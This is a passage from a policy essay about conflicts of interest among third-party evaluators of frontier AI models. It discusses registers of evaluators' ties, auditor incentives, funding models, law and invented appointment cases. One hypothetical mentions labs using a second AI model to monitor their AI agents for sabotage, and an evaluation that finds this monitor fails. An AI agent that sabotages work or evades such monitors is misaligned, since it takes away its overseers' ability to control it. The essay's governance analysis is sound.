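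Open Payments is relatively complete because the law requires companies to report. In most countries, drug industry associations run the databases, and many let doctors opt out. In the United Kingdom, only about 55% of payments appear under an individual's name. A voluntary register of AI evaluators would probably have similar gaps, and the people with the most awkward ties would have the most reason to stay off it.

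### The Lieber case

A database of US companies' payments would not have revealed Charles Lieber's second post, because a Chinese university was paying him. Lieber chaired Harvard's chemistry department, and his research group received more than $15 million in US federal grants between 2008 and 2019. In 2012 he signed a three-year contract with Wuhan University of Technology under the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese government programme for recruiting leading scientists. The contract offered him up to $50,000 a month, up to $150,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan. Harvard did not know about the arrangement, according to the US Department of Justice's *Harvard University Professor Convicted of Making False Statements and Tax Offenses* (2021).

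Part of the relationship was public. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Professor Accused of Misleading Government Investigators* (2020) quotes a *New York Times* report that Lieber had "made no secret of his work with Chinese partners". In 2013 he helped found a laboratory in Wuhan that had both universities' names in its title. Harvard also had records of his November 2011 trip to the Wuhan university, which federal investigators later cited in an affidavit. A colleague could have known about the laboratory and the trip without suspecting that he received a salary.

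In December 2021 the jury found Lieber guilty of making false statements, filing false tax returns and failing to report a foreign bank account. It did not convict him for holding the post, and none of the charges concerned his research results. He had told Defense Department investigators in April 2018 that nobody had ever asked him to join the Thousand Talents Plan, and in January 2019 he caused Harvard to tell the National Institutes of Health that he had never taken part. The judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in prison, two years of supervised release with six months of home confinement, and a $50,000 fine, according to the IRS's *Former Harvard University professor sentenced for lying about his affiliation* (2023). He now runs a state-funded laboratory in Shenzhen that works on brain-computer interfaces, Malay Mail (2026) reports.

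The first of these false statements came six years after the contract. Harvard might have learned of the salary sooner if someone had seen the joint laboratory's name and asked for the agreement behind it. Similarly, if an evaluator's website mentions an advisory role or a joint project with a lab, the evaluating body should ask to see the contract rather than accept a description of it.

### A public register of evaluators' ties

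AI has no equivalent of Open Payments, although labs already have most of the information it would need. They know whom they pay, who uses their free tokens or unreleased models, and, while the lab is private, who owns its shares. A listed company's filings name its directors and largest shareholders, but not an evaluator with $50,000 of its shares. Anyone checking a declaration today has to search websites, CVs and old papers, as Joseph Bak-Coleman and his colleagues did for social media researchers.

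Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, but do not specify what each entry should contain. The most useful entries are those a second party can confirm or contradict.

| Entry | Who reports it | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, consulting and advisory posts, paid or unpaid | Evaluator | The lab, from its payroll and contracts |
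| Shares or options in a private lab | Evaluator | The lab, from its list of shareholders |
| Shares in a listed lab | Evaluator | Usually nobody, unless the evaluator provides a broker's statement |
| Free tokens and early access to models | Evaluator's organisation | The lab, from its usage records |
| University posts and leave | Evaluator | The university |
| Relatives' jobs and shares | Evaluator | Usually nobody |
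| Evaluations worked on, with role and any recusal | Evaluating body | Co-authors and the lab |

The public version of the register could show amounts of money in ranges and leave out relatives' names. Labs would send their own lists to the register's staff once or twice a year, and the staff would compare them with the evaluators' entries. Declarations of shares in listed labs and of relatives' interests would still depend largely on the evaluators' honesty.

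Matching by name would produce false accusations. Suppose a register covers 300 evaluators. Sixty have ties to labs, and 12 of those fail to declare one. If the matching wrongly attributes a payment to 2% of the 240 people without ties, it produces about five false alarms alongside the 12 real omissions. The register should therefore give each person a fixed ID number, as US doctors have, and let them respond before it publishes a mismatch.

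None of the obvious candidates to keep the register is ideal. The AI Evaluator Forum could start soonest because it already has a checklist, but its founding members include METR, AVERI and other organisations whose staff would be on the register. The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the labs, and the UK's AISI and the US CAISI evaluate models themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum could run a first version using the labs' data, then hand the register to a non-profit that neither builds nor evaluates models.

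Making ties public may not change what people do. Before Open Payments, some US states had their own databases of payments to doctors. An analysis described in *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* found that these databases led to very little, statistically insignificant switching from brand-name drugs to cheaper generic ones. A register would help an evaluating body choose its team, but it would not stop the lab from choosing which body does the evaluation.

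### The Gujarat experiment

In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client, much as an AI evaluator risks losing access to the next model. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for some plants.

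The sample was 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports studies of development programmes. The other 240 plants kept the old system, while 233 entered a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements, and the auditors did not choose which.
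- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. However, the experiment had changed only the auditors' incentives and left the pollution limits as they were.

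The experiment is stronger evidence than the medical studies of sponsorship because plants were randomly chosen for the new system. It also measured how auditors behaved in their real jobs, unlike the auditing experiments with invented cases. But the plants in the new system got random assignment of auditors, central payment and rechecks together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. Adopting only central payment might have a much smaller effect.

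Pollution is also easier to check than an AI model's safety. An inspector can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second team can rerun a model evaluation if the lab keeps the same version available, but the two teams may reasonably disagree about which successes to count or how much doubt is acceptable. Rechecks would therefore work better for scores than for conclusions.

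### What random assignment and rechecks could do for AI

Suppose five qualified evaluators differ in strictness, and their chances of approving a borderline model are 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. A lab that knows this and can choose its own evaluator will pick the one with an 80% chance of approving the model. A random draw gives the lab a 60% chance of approval. If the lab may veto one evaluator without giving a reason, it will veto the strictest, and its chance rises to 65%. With two vetoes, it rises to 70%. The organisers of a draw should therefore remove people with ties beforehand and require the lab to prove any further objection, as the European Commission does for the experts it appoints.

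Rechecks make softening a report riskier. In the earlier worked example, the evaluator did better by reporting honestly once the chance of exposure passed 3.5%. A second team that rechecks one evaluation in ten and detects half of the softened reports it sees would raise that chance to 5%. For the evaluator with unvested shares, the threshold is 8.4%, so the team would have to recheck about 17% of evaluations.

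The main practical objection to drawing evaluators at random is delay. Anthropic gave METR ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1, and a draw followed by contracts and security checks could easily take longer. The organisers could avoid this by vetting a group of evaluators once a year and drawing each lab's evaluator before the model is ready. But a draw is impossible if only one qualified person has no ties to the lab, which may happen in a subject such as biology.

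### Who should pay

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. AI companies would contribute, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set the entry requirements, and move evaluators to a different company after a fixed period. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference. The paper compares the fund to the German inspection association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865.

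At 0.05%, a company that spends $19 billion a year would pay about $10 million, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. If five companies paid $30 million each, the fund would have $150 million a year, enough for 300 evaluators at $500,000 each, including computing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety at specialised non-profits and government institutes, so the fund could run short of evaluators to hire before it ran short of money.

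A lab that rents its computing may have little capital spending, so total spending on computing would be a fairer basis for the levy. A more serious problem is that the proposal relies on the labs to keep paying. If they can leave the fund after a year of harsh reports, its managers have the same reason to please them as an individual evaluator does now. Contributions fixed for several years, or required by law, would reduce that pressure.

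Other payers have their own interests. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators and business customers as possible alternatives. They don't recommend any one model because there is so little evidence about which works, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. An insurer wants an accurate estimate of the risk because it pays for the harm. But its loss is capped at the policy limit, so it has less reason to investigate a catastrophe that would cost far more. Some insurers have also begun to exclude harm from AI altogether.

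An evaluator that still takes money from labs can at least avoid depending on a single lab. Other kinds of auditing commonly set a warning level at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees from one client. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least ten of them to stay within 10%, or seven to stay within 15%. Hardly that many frontier labs hire outside evaluators, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other work. METR avoids the fee problem by refusing money from labs, but it still depends on them for access.

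### Standard contracts and an oversight body

For most outside evaluations, the lab and the evaluator negotiate a new confidential contract, and some labs do not name the evaluator. Standard terms would make it harder for a lab to seek out the evaluator that accepts the weakest terms. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements, and the AI Evaluator Forum recommends minimum terms. Labs could adopt a standard contract within months and at little cost, but they would still decide whom to hire.

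An oversight body would check the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval. It would accredit evaluators, inspect their work, and fine or disqualify those who seriously break the rules. It could also have a second evaluator with the same access repeat an audit, much like the rechecks in Gujarat.

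Such a body would need new laws, which could take years. It would also have to write rules for a technology that changes within months, and evaluators might end up just following those rules instead of looking for new dangers. Brundage and colleagues propose that, in the meantime, companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public reports on the quality of audits. One measure they suggest is how often different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would also help show whether evaluators with ties to labs are more lenient.

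The labs or the evaluators could capture the body, because the people who understand the work mostly come from one or the other. To limit this risk, Brundage and colleagues want many board members from outside both groups, several sources of funding, and more than one government with the power to appoint and remove the board. They also propose training academics, including graduate students, as auditors who could earn extra income. This would enlarge the pool of auditors but also create many new side appointments for the body to track.

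| Remedy | Who chooses the evaluator | Cost or delay | Route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contract | The lab | Low cost, possible within months | Labs write the terms |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | About $10–50 million a year for each large company | Managers depend on labs' contributions |
| Random draw with rechecks | Chance | A second team for some evaluations, and vetting in advance | Labs veto strict evaluators |
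| Oversight body | The lab, from an accredited list | Probably years, because it needs new laws | Board and staff come from labs or evaluators |

Standard contracts could include a clause that lets a second team repeat a sample of the tests. This is the easiest place to start, and it would bring one part of the Gujarat system to AI without waiting for a fund or a new law. A pooled fund would do more to reduce the lab's influence, but only if the lab cannot withdraw its money or veto the fund's choices.

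### What the law requires

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives labs one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues explain that signatories whose models pose systemic risk, meaning the possibility of very large-scale harm, must have independent outsiders evaluate those models if they can find qualified people. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed.

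The Code also covers models that are already on the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories must give enough independent external evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of these models, including some with minimal safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not retaliate, legally or technically, against those who test and publish in good faith and follow basic safety rules. Evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days, although a lab may delay publication longer if it would raise a serious risk.

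These terms give some protection to an evaluator who fears losing access, but it would be hard to prove that a lab had left someone out of its next evaluation as punishment. The lab also still chooses its evaluators. How independent they must be was still unsettled in 2026, so the European Commission planned a workshop on the question.

California relies on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved. As enacted, the law does not require a lab to use third-party evaluators or define independence, so a lab could comply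 by reporting that no outsider took part. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but California's governor vetoed it in 2024.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too relies mainly on large developers publishing their safety plans and reporting incidents, not on compulsory independent audits.

### Who can impose a penalty

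| Who can act | Against whom | For what | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, since August 2026 | Lab | Breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| European Commission | Expert it appointed | Serious doubt about independence | End of the appointment |
| California's attorney general | Large developer | Breaking SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
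| New York's attorney general, from 2027 | Large developer | Breaking the RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| US federal courts | Anyone | Lying to federal authorities | Five years in prison and a $250,000 fine per charge |

The fines for breaking AI laws fall on labs, not on evaluators who hide a tie. An evaluator who lied to CAISI, a federal body, about a tie could face the same kind of charge as Lieber. One who lied to a private evaluation organisation might lose their job, and a university could suspend them, as Córdoba did with its chemist. Neither employer could stop them from evaluating models elsewhere, but an oversight body could, by withdrawing their accreditation. Until such a body exists, evaluation organisations can write penalties into contracts, such as a published correction, repayment of fees and a fixed period without evaluation work.

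## Five appointments worked through from declaration to decision

The rules of Apollo Research, Brundage and colleagues, and the EU's scientific panel lead to different decisions on many real appointments. The cases below involve four invented people, one of whom appears twice. All four have a tie to Lab A, an invented developer whose shares trade at $100. The Commission wrote the panel's rule for advisers, so the results assume an evaluating body has adopted it for its own team.

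| Person and task | Apollo Research | Brundage and colleagues | EU scientific panel | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henrik Dahl, a professor with a part-time job and options at Lab A, would lead an evaluation of Lab A | Recused | Not independent | Excluded | Excluded |
| Dahl would join an evaluation of Lab B | Not covered | May take part if he discloses the job | Excluded | Limited role |
| Tomas Reiter, a full-time Lab A researcher with an unpaid university title, evaluates Lab A's model | Recused | Not independent | Excluded | Excluded |
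| Ilse Maas, a government scientist whose university group depends on Lab A's computing credits, would lead an evaluation of Lab A | Not covered | May lead if she discloses the credits | Probably eligible, but declares the credits, and officials decide | Limited role |
| Ruth Petrie, who left Lab A seven months ago and still owns shares, would lead an evaluation of Lab A | Recused | Cannot lead, but may take a narrow role if she discloses the shares | Probably eligible, but declares the job and shares, and officials decide | Limited role |

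The three rules give the same result only for people who currently work for the assessed lab. Apollo's rule would bar Petrie but not stop Dahl from evaluating Lab B, while the panel's rule would exclude Dahl and might admit Petrie.

### A professor who works for the assessed lab

Henrik Dahl spends one day a week at Lab A, which pays him $80,000 a year. He also has vested options to buy 10,000 of its shares at $60 each. An evaluating body wants him to lead its evaluation of Lab A's next model.

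The body would get a leader who knows how Lab A builds its models, and the university would get its name on a prominent report. Dahl would get a public role that few academics have. Lab A, which he already advises, would get a professor's signed verdict on its model.

Dahl must declare his pay, his duties, and the number, exercise price and expiry date of his options. The exercise price matters because options magnify changes in the share price. If he exercised them today, he would make $400,000. If a critical finding lowered the share price by 2%, to $98, he would make $20,000 less, as much as someone with $1 million of shares would lose. These figures ignore the extra value that options have before they expire. An evaluating body that knew only that the options were worth $400,000 would greatly underestimate his stake. If the finding also raised his chance of losing the job by 10 percentage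 points, its total expected cost to him would be $28,000.

Dahl might offer to do the evaluation on his university days. His outside work would be within a limit such as Stanford's, but he would still own the options while working for the university.

Henrik Dahl should have no part in the evaluation, though he can answer the team's questions as a member of Lab A's staff. If he does, the report could say: "Henrik Dahl, who works part-time for Lab A and holds options on its shares, answered our questions on the lab's behalf and had no other role." To lead a later evaluation of Lab A, he would have to leave the job, dispose of the options and wait 12 months, and he could never evaluate a model he had helped to build.

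### The same professor and a rival's model

The evaluating body then asks Dahl to join its evaluation of a model from Lab B, Lab A's main competitor. Lab B would get a skilled tester, and a favourable finding might be more convincing with a competitor's adviser on the team. Dahl would learn how another lab works, and Lab A might benefit from what he learned. He must again declare his job and options, plus any work at Lab A on products that compete with Lab B's.

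Under the Apollo Research rule, Dahl could score Lab B's model the week after stepping aside from Lab A's. The equity rule proposed by Brundage and colleagues would even let him lead the evaluation if he disclosed his indirect conflicts. Only the EU panel's rule would exclude him.

Readers could not tell from disclosure alone which results would serve Dahl's interests, but a ban on ties to any lab would exclude too many people. The evaluating body can ask two questions to help decide how much Dahl may do.

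Dahl's role should depend partly on whether a finding about Lab B would also apply to his employer, Lab A. Suppose both labs use a second AI model to watch their AI agents for sabotage. If the evaluation showed that this method fails at Lab B, customers and officials would ask whether it also fails at Lab A. Dahl would in effect be judging his own employer's safeguard, so he should take no part in the evaluation. If the evaluation covered a weakness found only in Lab B's model, he could take some part.

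The other question is whether Dahl would see Lab B's secrets. Companies negotiating a merger sometimes use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues mention these teams as a possible model for AI audits. Dahl could not easily join one, because he returns to Lab A every week. Even if he never repeated a secret, knowing that a method had failed at Lab B might stop him from recommending it at Lab A.

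Adding someone with a tie to Lab B would not make the team neutral, because that person and Dahl would both benefit from a lenient verdict on a method that both labs use, even if they disagreed about which lab's model is safer.

If the evaluation does not cover a shared method, Dahl can suggest tests and criticise the plan in writing, using only public information. He should not see the model, the scores or the draft. These limits are less strict than Paul Christiano's recusal from all model evaluations, but Christiano is on OpenAI's board and so helps oversee the whole organisation. The report could say: "Henrik Dahl, who suggested tests but saw no confidential material, works part-time for Lab A, a competitor, and holds options on its shares worth $250,000–$500,000."

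### A lab employee who lists a university first

Tomas Reiter works full-time at Lab A and owns shares in it. He is also an unpaid adjunct at a university, where he gives two lectures a year. He publishes an evaluation of Lab A's model and lists the university before the lab in his affiliations.

The university gains a paper that lists it as an affiliation, although it contributed nothing to the work. Reiter gains some academic standing, and Lab A gains an evaluation that a hurried reader could mistake for an outside one. Reiter must tell the publisher about his job, his shares, Lab A's right to review the text and how little the university post involves. He should also tell the university, because readers may assume that it supervised the work.

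All three rules would keep Reiter off an independent evaluation of Lab A. But they only cover who may take part, so they don't stop him from publishing his own paper or determine which affiliation he lists first. Labs routinely evaluate their own models, and his paper may be very good. The problem is the impression given by the order of his affiliations.

Brundage and colleagues note that companies sometimes call their internal auditors independent because the auditors work separately from the product teams. They consider that too little independence for credible assurance. Reiter's university title gives him even less, since nobody at the university checks his work.

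A simple way to choose the order is to list first the institution that paid for the work and could have changed or stopped the paper. Here that is Lab A. If the university had paid Reiter for the work during a sabbatical and Lab A had no say over the text, he could reasonably list the university first. He would still be a Lab A employee with shares, so the evaluation would not be independent.

Reiter can lead Lab A's own evaluation but should not take part in one presented as independent. He could write in his paper, "This is Lab A's own evaluation of its model, by a full-time employee who owns shares in the company and has an unpaid title at University C."

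### A scientist whose university group depends on the lab

Ilse Maas works at a government institute while on leave from a university, to which she will return in June 2028. She owns no lab shares and receives no pay from any lab. But Lab A gives her university group free computing worth $600,000 a year, about three-quarters of all the computing the group uses. The institute asks her to lead its evaluation of Lab A's model.

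The institute gains an expert it might not be able to hire permanently, and the university can advertise her public role. Maas gains access to unreleased models and keeps her university job. Lab A gains research that uses its models and perhaps some goodwill from a future evaluator.

If a critical finding raised the chance of losing the credits by 10 percentage points, the group's expected loss would be $60,000 a year. That is more than twice Dahl's $28,000, yet all three rules exclude Dahl from evaluating Lab A and none automatically excludes Maas. Maas would not lose any money herself, but her students might be unable to finish their projects. The risk would be much smaller if Lab A gave credits through a standard programme whose managers knew nothing about her evaluation. If the chance of losing them rose by only 1 percentage point, the expected loss would be $6,000 a year.

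Apollo Research refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, but this rule does not clearly cover this tie because the credits go to the group. Apollo has published no similar rule about the other institutions where its staff hold posts. Brundage and colleagues' ban on direct equity would not stop Maas from leading.

Under the EU panel's rule, the answer may depend on who signed the agreement for the credits. If the university signed it, Maas has no contract with Lab A. If she signed it herself, officials would have to decide whether it could affect her independence. Either way, the European Commission's form covers support, including non-monetary support, that "you, or the research entity to which you belong" received in the past five years. Someone on leave might argue that she no longer belongs to the group, so an evaluating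 body should ask specifically about any institution the person expects to return to.

The European Commission's separate rule for experts who test models is less clear. Officials must consider shared "resources", which could include computing. Uuk thought the draft left out computing access, research funding and institutional dependence, and the final regulation kept the same list.

ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from an Irish civil liberties group to the Commission, argues for avoiding such conflicts altogether. ICCL says AI companies have invested heavily in universities to influence regulators indirectly. It also warns that companies could successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel were not objectively impartial, as happened in a drug case in March 2024. This is a serious concern for a government institute, which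 could have a sound finding overturned because of who produced it.

ICCL expected the Commission to find enough academics without conflicts, but the same letter quotes a senior US justice official who said that truly neutral academic experts were becoming rare in several fields. If that is also true of AI, a ban on every institutional tie would leave few candidates. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls it impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone with past connections to labs, and favours disclosing and managing conflicts in proportion to their seriousness. Its argument is about people's own connections, but it is even stronger for a whole university's ties because they affect many more people.

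A workable rule would depend on how close the money is to the evaluator:

- **Research group:** treat the support as a personal tie if the assessed lab provides more than 15% of the group's budget or computing.
- **Department:** disclose the support, but let the person lead unless they help to raise or spend the money.
- **Rest of the university:** disclose only large gifts, unless the person is a dean or has another role in obtaining them.

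The 15% limit is a judgement, taken from the warning level that some auditors use for fees from one client. Maas's group is so far above it that the exact limit hardly matters in her case.

She must declare the value of the credits, their end date, Lab A's right to withdraw them, and any part she plays in renewing them. She can suggest tests and run them under a fixed plan, while a colleague without ties chooses the tests, scores doubtful attempts and signs the report. She could lead the evaluation if another supplier replaced most of the credits. A written promise from Lab A to continue the credits until after her return would help less, because the group would eventually need to renew them. If the renewal came up during the evaluation, the institute could have her withdraw until it had decided what she could do, as Uuk proposes for experts whose independence comes into doubt.

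SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, states in every public report whether it received funding for the work. A similar statement about the institute would not cover Maas's tie to Lab A, because the lab's support goes to her university. The report should add: "Ilse Maas, who ran the tests under a fixed plan, is on leave from a university group that gets about 75% of its computing free from Lab A."

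### A former employee who cannot sell her shares

Ruth Petrie leaves Lab A in May 2026 and joins an evaluator. In December, the evaluator asks her to lead an evaluation of Lab A's latest model. She owns 8,000 Lab A shares, worth $800,000, and cannot sell them before August 2027. A 2% fall in the share price would cost her $16,000.

The evaluator gains someone who knows where Lab A's tests are weak, and Petrie can use that knowledge in public. Lab A gets an evaluator who needs little explanation of its systems and may still be on good terms with its staff.

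She must declare the date she left, the models and methods she worked on, her shares and when she can sell them, and any promise not to criticise Lab A. Her eligibility for the EU panel could depend on that promise. The European Commission's call, read literally, could exclude a former employee who still has a confidentiality agreement with a lab. The Commission's regulation is worded more narrowly, so an ordinary duty to keep trade secrets probably would not exclude her under it, but a promise never to criticise the lab could.

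Apollo's rule would bar Petrie from this evaluation until she sold her shares, but might let her take part the next day. Brundage and colleagues' rule would stop her from leading it while she owned the shares and might require her to wait after selling them. The 12-month wait suggested earlier ends in May 2027, but she cannot sell until August, so she could not lead an evaluation of Lab A before then.

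If she ran the tests before August, she might learn something that would move Lab A's share price and then be unable to sell her shares legally that month. This would prolong the conflict that her limited role was meant to control. She should therefore suggest tests in writing before the evaluation begins and see neither the unreleased model nor its results. Maas, who has no shares to sell, can run tests.

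Petrie may also have strong feelings about Lab A. If she resigned over its safety practices, she might judge its model too harshly despite owning the shares. Kalkar and colleagues observe that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. The European Commission's form covers part of this with a question about offices or positions in which the candidate defended an opinion in the field. An evaluating body could ask about public campaigns for or against the assessed lab, but it should not treat every criticism as a conflict, because people who have studied a lab closely often have opinions about it.

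The report could say: "Ruth Petrie suggested tests but saw no results. She left Lab A in May 2026 and owns $500,000–$1 million of its shares, which she cannot sell before August 2027."

### Checking the work of people with limited roles

Dahl, Maas and Petrie could all influence an evaluation through the tests they suggest, so someone without ties should review their contributions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), for example, went through RAND's review process. The reviewers received the full text of the authors' disclosure and had to consider whether the interviews, workshops or scoring could have favoured the authors' interests. They also judged whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

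The paper cites research suggesting that reviewers examine work more closely when they know about conflicts. But the trial with 1,480 manuscripts, described earlier, found that showing reviewers only the authors' declarations had no significant effect on their ratings. RAND's reviewers also had specific questions to answer, which may work better.

For Dahl, the reviewer could check whether the tests he suggested mainly target weaknesses that Lab A's model does not have. For Petrie, the reviewer could compare her suggestions with the subjects she worked on at Lab A and ask about any she left out. Maas would also run the tests, so the reviewer should check the logs for runs she stopped early or repeated without a reason in the plan.
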